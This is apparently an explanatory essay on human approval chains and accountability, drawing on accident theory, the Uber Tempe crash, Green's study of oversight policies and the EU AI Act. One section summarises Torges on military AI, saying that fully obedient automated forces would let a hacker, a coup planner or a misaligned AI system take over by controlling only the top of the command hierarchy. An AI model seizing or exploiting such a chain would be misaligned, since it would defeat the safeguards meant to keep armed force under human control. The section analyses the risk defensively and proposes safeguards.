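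A good record can also discourage learning. In Dulac and colleagues' model of the space shuttle programme, fixing problems made managers complacent, so they put less effort into safety. Accidents did not follow immediately, which made the cuts look harmless. Foam had been breaking off the shuttle's fuel tank for two decades before a piece fatally damaged *Columbia* in 2003. By the calculation used for seeded errors, even 100 strikes without a disaster would have shown, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the risk per strike was below about 3 per cent.

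Before an organisation relies on learning from near misses, it can check what it changed after the last few. If it can't name anything, it has little reason to expect to learn from the next one. NORAD changed how it ran tests after the false alarm of 1979, whereas Babcock & Wilcox delayed its warning after Davis-Besse.

### Whether anyone can test the theories

Perrow acknowledged in a footnote that his reasoning might be circular, because he may have judged how complex and tightly coupled a system was partly from a rough idea of how often it had system accidents. He wrote that a proper test would need more rigorous concepts and would have to use systems he had not already examined. Leveson's group would classify each system by its actual design instead of giving a whole industry one position on the chart.

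The group also objects that accident rates do not match Perrow's chart. He places aircraft and nuclear weapons among the systems most prone to system accidents, yet airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. These are fair challenges, but the group's other examples are weaker. It cites refineries and chemical plants as dangerous kinds of manufacturing, a category Perrow rated as low-risk, but his chart lists chemical plants separately, in the most accident-prone corner. The group also cites mining, but Perrow attributes most mining accidents to ordinary component failures, which his theory is not meant to predict.

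This defence makes the theory harder to test, because somebody has to decide after each accident whether it counts as a system accident. Few do, and by Perrow's own account the *Challenger* disaster, Bhopal, Chernobyl and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill did not, because people had made large, avoidable mistakes. He replies that calling an accident "normal" means that it is built into the system, not that it happens often. After the Fukushima nuclear disaster, Perrow (2011) repeated in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that such accidents will happen despite the best attempts to prevent them.

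If most catastrophes come from avoidable mistakes, better management could prevent most of them. This is the strongest argument for trying the other two schools' remedies first. Perrow could still be right that a few accidents would remain, and even a few may be unacceptable if the technology is dangerous enough.

It also takes a long time to measure how often rare accidents happen. At the time of Three Mile Island, the industry had fewer than 35 reactor-years of experience with reactors that large. Even 35 reactor-years without an accident would have shown, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the rate was below about one accident every 12 reactor-years. In *Beyond Body Counts*, a review of Perrow's book, Kelman asked how far experience would make interactions less unexpected. If it does, an early accident rate will overstate the later risk, as long as the design stays much the same.

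High-reliability theory has its own problem with evidence, because its researchers chose organisations with good records and looked for the reasons, but organisations with bad records might have the same habits. Karlene Roberts proposed calling an organisation highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. Dulac and colleagues object that almost any hazardous organisation would pass this test, since it could in theory fail every second. They would compare accidents per unit of activity, and by that measure aircraft carrier landings are relatively dangerous. *Organizing for Reliability* adds that the original studies examined parts of larger organisations, which may not have been representative of the whole.

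Leveson's approach has not passed a decisive test either. Her group lists many systems where it has used the method. This shows that the method is practical, but not that accidents became rarer.

### Deciding about a particular approval chain

An organisation does not have to wait for this debate to end, because what it finds wrong with its own chain often points to one choice:

| What the organisation finds | Choice it favours | Example |
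|---|---|---|
| Approvers miss different errors, or nobody checks | More or better checks | Knight Capital's unchecked eighth server |
| Approvers share a false source, or the design makes the error easy | A simpler or different design | Citibank's loan software |
| A remaining error could be catastrophic, and an alternative exists | Not doing it | Launching missiles on warning |

The third row is the hardest to judge, because people disagree about what would be lost by choosing the alternative. Perrow's two questions still help to identify what is in dispute. Defenders of launch on warning, for example, mostly disagree with its critics about how much harm waiting would do, and more evidence about the miss rates of warning officers would not settle that.

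An organisation can also limit the problem without giving up the whole activity. Leveson's group knows of only one organisation that has clearly succeeded in putting safety above everything else, the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme. It covers only the parts of a submarine that keep water out and the systems needed to recover from flooding. In the programme's first 45 years, no submarine was lost through a failure of hull integrity. The Navy can be uncompromising about flooding because a flooded submarine can't carry out its mission either. A bank or hospital could similarly choose one or two outcomes that it will never trade against speed, and accept ordinary compromises elsewhere.

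### When machines replace people who could refuse

In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Torges (2026) argues that replacing people with machines in an army could remove an important safeguard, even though it can look like simplification. Armies depend on obedience, but officers and soldiers keep a little discretion. They can question an order that doesn't fit what they see, carry out a reckless one slowly, or refuse one that is plainly unlawful. People lower down therefore don't automatically carry out a corrupt order from the top.

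Machines that always obey would remove this protection. The US Air Force is developing drones that fly alongside a crewed aircraft in place of human wingmen, who can hesitate or refuse orders. Next, a lead drone could receive a general objective and divide the work among a swarm. If automation continued up the hierarchy, one person might eventually command a fully automated force. A hacker, somebody planning a coup or a misaligned AI system would then need to control only the top of the hierarchy.

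Torges adds that the danger grows well before that point. Suppose a coup needs ten commanders to cooperate, and each has an even chance of cooperating. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten cooperate is about 1 in 1,000. If obedient machines replace five of them, the chance rises to 1 in 32, and if machines replace nine, it rises to 1 in 2. These numbers are invented, and real commanders who believed the same false story would not decide independently.

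Human approvers' poor record of spotting errors only partly answers this argument. A crew that launches a missile at a school may have no way of knowing that the target database is wrong, while soldiers ordered to fire on their own parliament can see for themselves what is wrong with the order. They might still obey, as the Greeneville's crew deferred to their captain, but a coup planner can't count on their obedience.

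Torges expects competition between countries to make automation hard to resist, so he borrows three safeguards from nuclear command. The first ensures that weapons act only on genuine orders, for example by authenticating them cryptographically. The second limits how much of the force any one point can control and avoids weaknesses that the whole force shares, which in Perrow's terms loosens the coupling. The third checks the order by requiring more than one person to commit the force, or by allowing subordinates to refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality. Engineers could build machines that refuse unlawful orders, but anyone able to change the machines' instructions might remove that restriction from all of them at once.

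Commanders have good reason to adopt the first two safeguards, which protect their control. The third restricts the commanders themselves, and they usually have to agree to it. The American nuclear chain of command has the same gap, because launching a missile requires two officers but the president alone can order the launch.

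## Finding causes and assigning responsibility afterwards

When an approval chain fails to prevent harm, people want to know what caused it and who should answer for it. The two inquiries can conflict, because a witness who expects punishment has reason to keep quiet. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents, therefore assigns no blame. American law also bars the use of the agency's reports in lawsuits for damages, according to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

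### Investigating when nobody broke a rule

Suppose an employee follows every rule in approving an AI agent's request to pay a supplier $40,000, but the money goes to a thief who had changed the supplier's account number in the company's database. An investigator can begin by recovering the request as it appeared on the employee's screen, along with the length of the queue and anything else the employee opened. The investigator can't rely on current records, because somebody has probably corrected the database since. Software that stores a copy of the screen with each approval makes this step much easier.

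An investigator already knows the outcome, which makes the warning signs look plainer than they were. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew an outcome judged it to have been more likely, and were largely unaware that this knowledge had influenced them. One safeguard is to give ten similar employees the same payment request, mixed with ordinary ones, without telling them that any went wrong. James Reason recommended a simpler version, the substitution test, in which the investigator asks whether a comparable person would have acted differently. If eight of the ten employees approve the payment, replacing the original employee would probably change little. But this result shows only that the employee acted like their colleagues, who may all have got into the habit of skipping a check.

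Writing that the employee "failed to notice" the new account number describes the accident but doesn't explain it. The investigator needs to find out why approving looked right. Perhaps the screen showed only the supplier's name, or the last 20 changes of account had all been genuine. Somebody decided what the screen shows, how many requests one person handles and who may edit the database. The investigator should ask what that person knew and which alternatives they rejected, with the same caution about hindsight. The investigator can reasonably stop at a decision that somebody can still change and that affects other approvals. The findings then have to reach the people still approving similar requests, which reportedly did not happen with the Minab inquiry.

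### Many hands and the moral crumple zone

If ten people each made a small, reasonable decision, nobody may seem responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands" in a 1980 article about public officials. He preferred to judge each official by what they contributed, what they knew or should have known, and whether they could have acted differently. He rejected always holding the person at the top responsible, since that person may have had no part in the decision. He also rejected blaming everyone collectively, because the people who contributed most can then hide among the rest.

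Blame can also fall too easily on one person. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a system they could barely control. This protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. The operators at Three Mile Island were one of her examples. The two problems often occur together, because an operator is easy to identify while the designers' decisions are spread across years and departments.

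### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and cameras:

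| Seconds before impact | The car | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Travels at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and discards her earlier positions at each change | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and begins a one-second pause without emergency braking | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
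| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travels at 39 mph | Turns the steering wheel |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's operators routinely encountered people doing this, and their training covered it.

Vasquez's phone records showed that a television show was streaming throughout the trip. She looked down at the console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. Uber prohibited operators from using phones, so this was a broken rule or, if managers tolerated phone use, drift. Uber rarely checked, but it caught 18 operators breaking the rule between April 2017 and February 2018. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, which suggests that managers did not accept the practice. A random sample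 of cabin video from uneventful trips would have shown how common phone use was.

There were no federal safety standards for automated driving systems, so Uber's own choices did not violate any. It had reasons for most of them:

| Uber's choice | Reason | Effect that night |
|---|---|---|
| One operator in each car instead of two | It could run more cars, and a new tablet had simplified the second operator's work | Nobody was there to notice that Vasquez was looking down |
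| A one-second pause before emergency braking | False alarms could make the car manoeuvre violently | The car gave no warning until 0.2 seconds before impact |
| Volvo's own emergency braking switched off | The two radar systems could interfere, and the brakes could not rank competing commands | The car lost a safeguard that avoided the collision in 17 of Volvo's 20 simulations |
| Infrequent checks of cabin video | None given | Investigators found no sign that Uber had ever reviewed video of Vasquez |

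Uber had stopped using a second operator less than five months before the crash, while other companies, such as Cruise, used two, according to Fortune (2019).

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road and the system because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

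### The case for holding the driver responsible

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death*, 2023). Uber settled with Herzberg's family. Fox News reported that prosecutors declined to criminally charge the company.

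This outcome resembles a moral crumple zone, but Vasquez had more control than Elish's term implies. She could take over by braking or steering at any moment. Uber had trained her for at least three weeks, and she only had to put her phone away to follow the rule. Herzberg was in clear view 350 feet ahead when the car first detected her. An operator who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked fully would have needed about 170 feet to stop, so even one who recognised the danger 2.6 seconds before impact could have stopped in time.

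One question in the Arizona State Law Journal article is whether anyone can reasonably be expected to respond instantly. Relying on an alert 0.2 seconds before impact would not have been reasonable, but an operator watching the road would not have needed to respond instantly. Holding operators responsible may also keep them attentive, as individual feedback did in the experiments on shared monitoring.

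Vasquez's lawyers argued that she had been looking at Uber's messaging app for employees while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. The cabin camera recorded her putting a phone in the console, but the spot was out of view. Records of which work messages she opened, and when, could help settle this. If she was reading them, Uber would bear more of the responsibility, because it had given her two tasks that she could not do at once.

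Vasquez's responsibility does not reduce Uber's. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and a company that relies on one person to monitor a system over many uneventful trips can predict that some operators will stop watching. After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in each car, began monitoring operators' attention in real time, left Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second pause. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Only Uber could make these changes, whatever punishment Vasquez received.

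### Green's study of 41 oversight policies

Governments face the same problem when they use algorithms to inform decisions about bail, benefits or policing. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) collected 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance and ten documents about controversial American risk-scoring tools. He sorted them by their main principle and compared those principles with published research on how people use algorithms.

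| Approach | Policies | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means | 20 | A nominal reviewer is enough to escape the restriction |
| Emphasise that people may overrule the algorithm | 14 | People often overrule it when it is right and follow it when it is wrong |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | No policy defines the term, and explanations can increase misplaced trust |

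Green concludes that these policies give a false sense of security, because they make officials comfortable with algorithms they would otherwise distrust. In one of his examples, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld one man's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that the score is useless if it can't change a sentence, and that if it can, the judge's discretion doesn't remove the court's doubts about its accuracy.

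He also argues that the policies shift blame to front-line staff. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed the investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, the agency would publish a report justifying its use, with experimental evidence that people can oversee the algorithm and that decisions improve. It would run the experiments first with members of the public, then with the staff who would do the work. An elected body such as a city council, or the public through a consultation, would then review the report, and the agency could not go ahead without approval. Tests with deliberately planted errors could supply part of the evidence.

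Some research is more favourable to human oversight. Green cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff were able to override many of its errors, and he accepts that better design could improve oversight. In the Swedish mammography trial, radiologists working with AI found more cancers. These two results weaken Green's general claim that people can't oversee algorithms, but they support his demand for evidence in each case, since oversight evidently works in some places and not in others.

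People may also want a human decision-maker for reasons other than accuracy, such as having somebody who will listen to an appeal. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the EU's AI Act may reflect a choice to tolerate some human error so that humans keep making the decisions. Green objects to relying on appeals because they begin only after the harm, and many people lack the means or knowledge to make one.

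His proposal could also protect bad human decisions if agencies have to test algorithms but not their existing practice. An agency can avoid this by measuring how well its staff make decisions now and including the result in its report.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

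None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. It also softened a separate duty to train staff. Organisations must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

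Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers may treat the clause on automation bias as a duty to display a notice. They argue that a notice is not enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. To prove a violation, experts would probably have to examine records of many decisions, including how quickly the overseer approved each case.

The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider the rule disproportionate, so the exception covers some of the most consequential uses.

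How much a second person helps depends on the system. Suppose that 96 of every 100 matches are wrong, as in Detroit, and that each reviewer misses 30 per cent of the wrong ones but accepts every correct one. One reviewer would confirm about 29 wrong matches along with the four correct ones. Two independent reviewers would confirm only about nine wrong matches, but most of the matches they confirmed would still be wrong. If both reviewers compared the same blurred photograph, they would tend to miss the same errors and so confirm more wrong matches.

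### Whether a duty to have an overseer encourages rubber-stamping

A legal duty encourages rubber-stamping when a signature is the easiest way to satisfy it. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts important decisions "based solely" on automated processing, which gives organisations a reason to add a person who changes nothing. The EU's Court of Justice partly closed this loophole in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. It held that a score can itself count as an automated decision if it determines in practice whether a lender grants a loan, even though someone at the lender formally decides. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation can follow the AI Act's oversight rules and still fall under the GDPR's restriction.

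The AI Act contains a similar incentive. A provider can classify some systems as not high-risk on the ground that they are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Providers make this judgement themselves, and no authority checks it before the system goes on sale. A provider can therefore exempt a system from the rules on effective human oversight by promising that people will review its output.

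Regulators could try to detect rubber-stamping by looking for overseers who almost always agree with the machine. Some of the guidance Green examined treats constant agreement as a warning sign. But this test can reward needless disagreement. If a system is right in 950 of 1,000 cases and its overseer has to overrule it in 100 to look independent, at least 50 of those overrulings will be wrong.

Removing the oversight duty would let organisations drop overseers who do catch errors. A duty to show how many errors overseers catch would be harder to meet with just a signature, and this is the strongest argument for Green's proposal.

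### What liability would change

Liability can give designers and operators a reason to care whether an approval step works, because they pay when it fails. Suppose a second operator in a test car costs $30 an hour and a fatal crash costs the company $10 million. The second operator is worth paying for if they prevent at least one such crash in about 333,000 hours. If the company expects to pay only $1 million because the first operator will take most of the blame, the second must prevent one in about 33,000 hours. The company then has much less reason to pay for the safeguard, even though the danger on the road is the same.

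When one company builds a system and another uses it, each should be responsible for what it controls. The designer chooses what the approver sees and how the system reacts when nobody responds, while the organisation using the system sets the workload and the penalties for refusing approval. A designer should not escape responsibility by telling users to check every output if it knows most of them won't.

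A 2024 EU directive on product liability treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defects, even without proof of negligence. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It applies to death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not help if an algorithm wrongly refused someone a benefit.

Companies that fear lawsuits may keep fewer records, which would make the next accident harder to prevent. The American rule on NTSB reports reduces this problem by keeping the Board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages. Courts can still obtain original evidence such as video and phone records.
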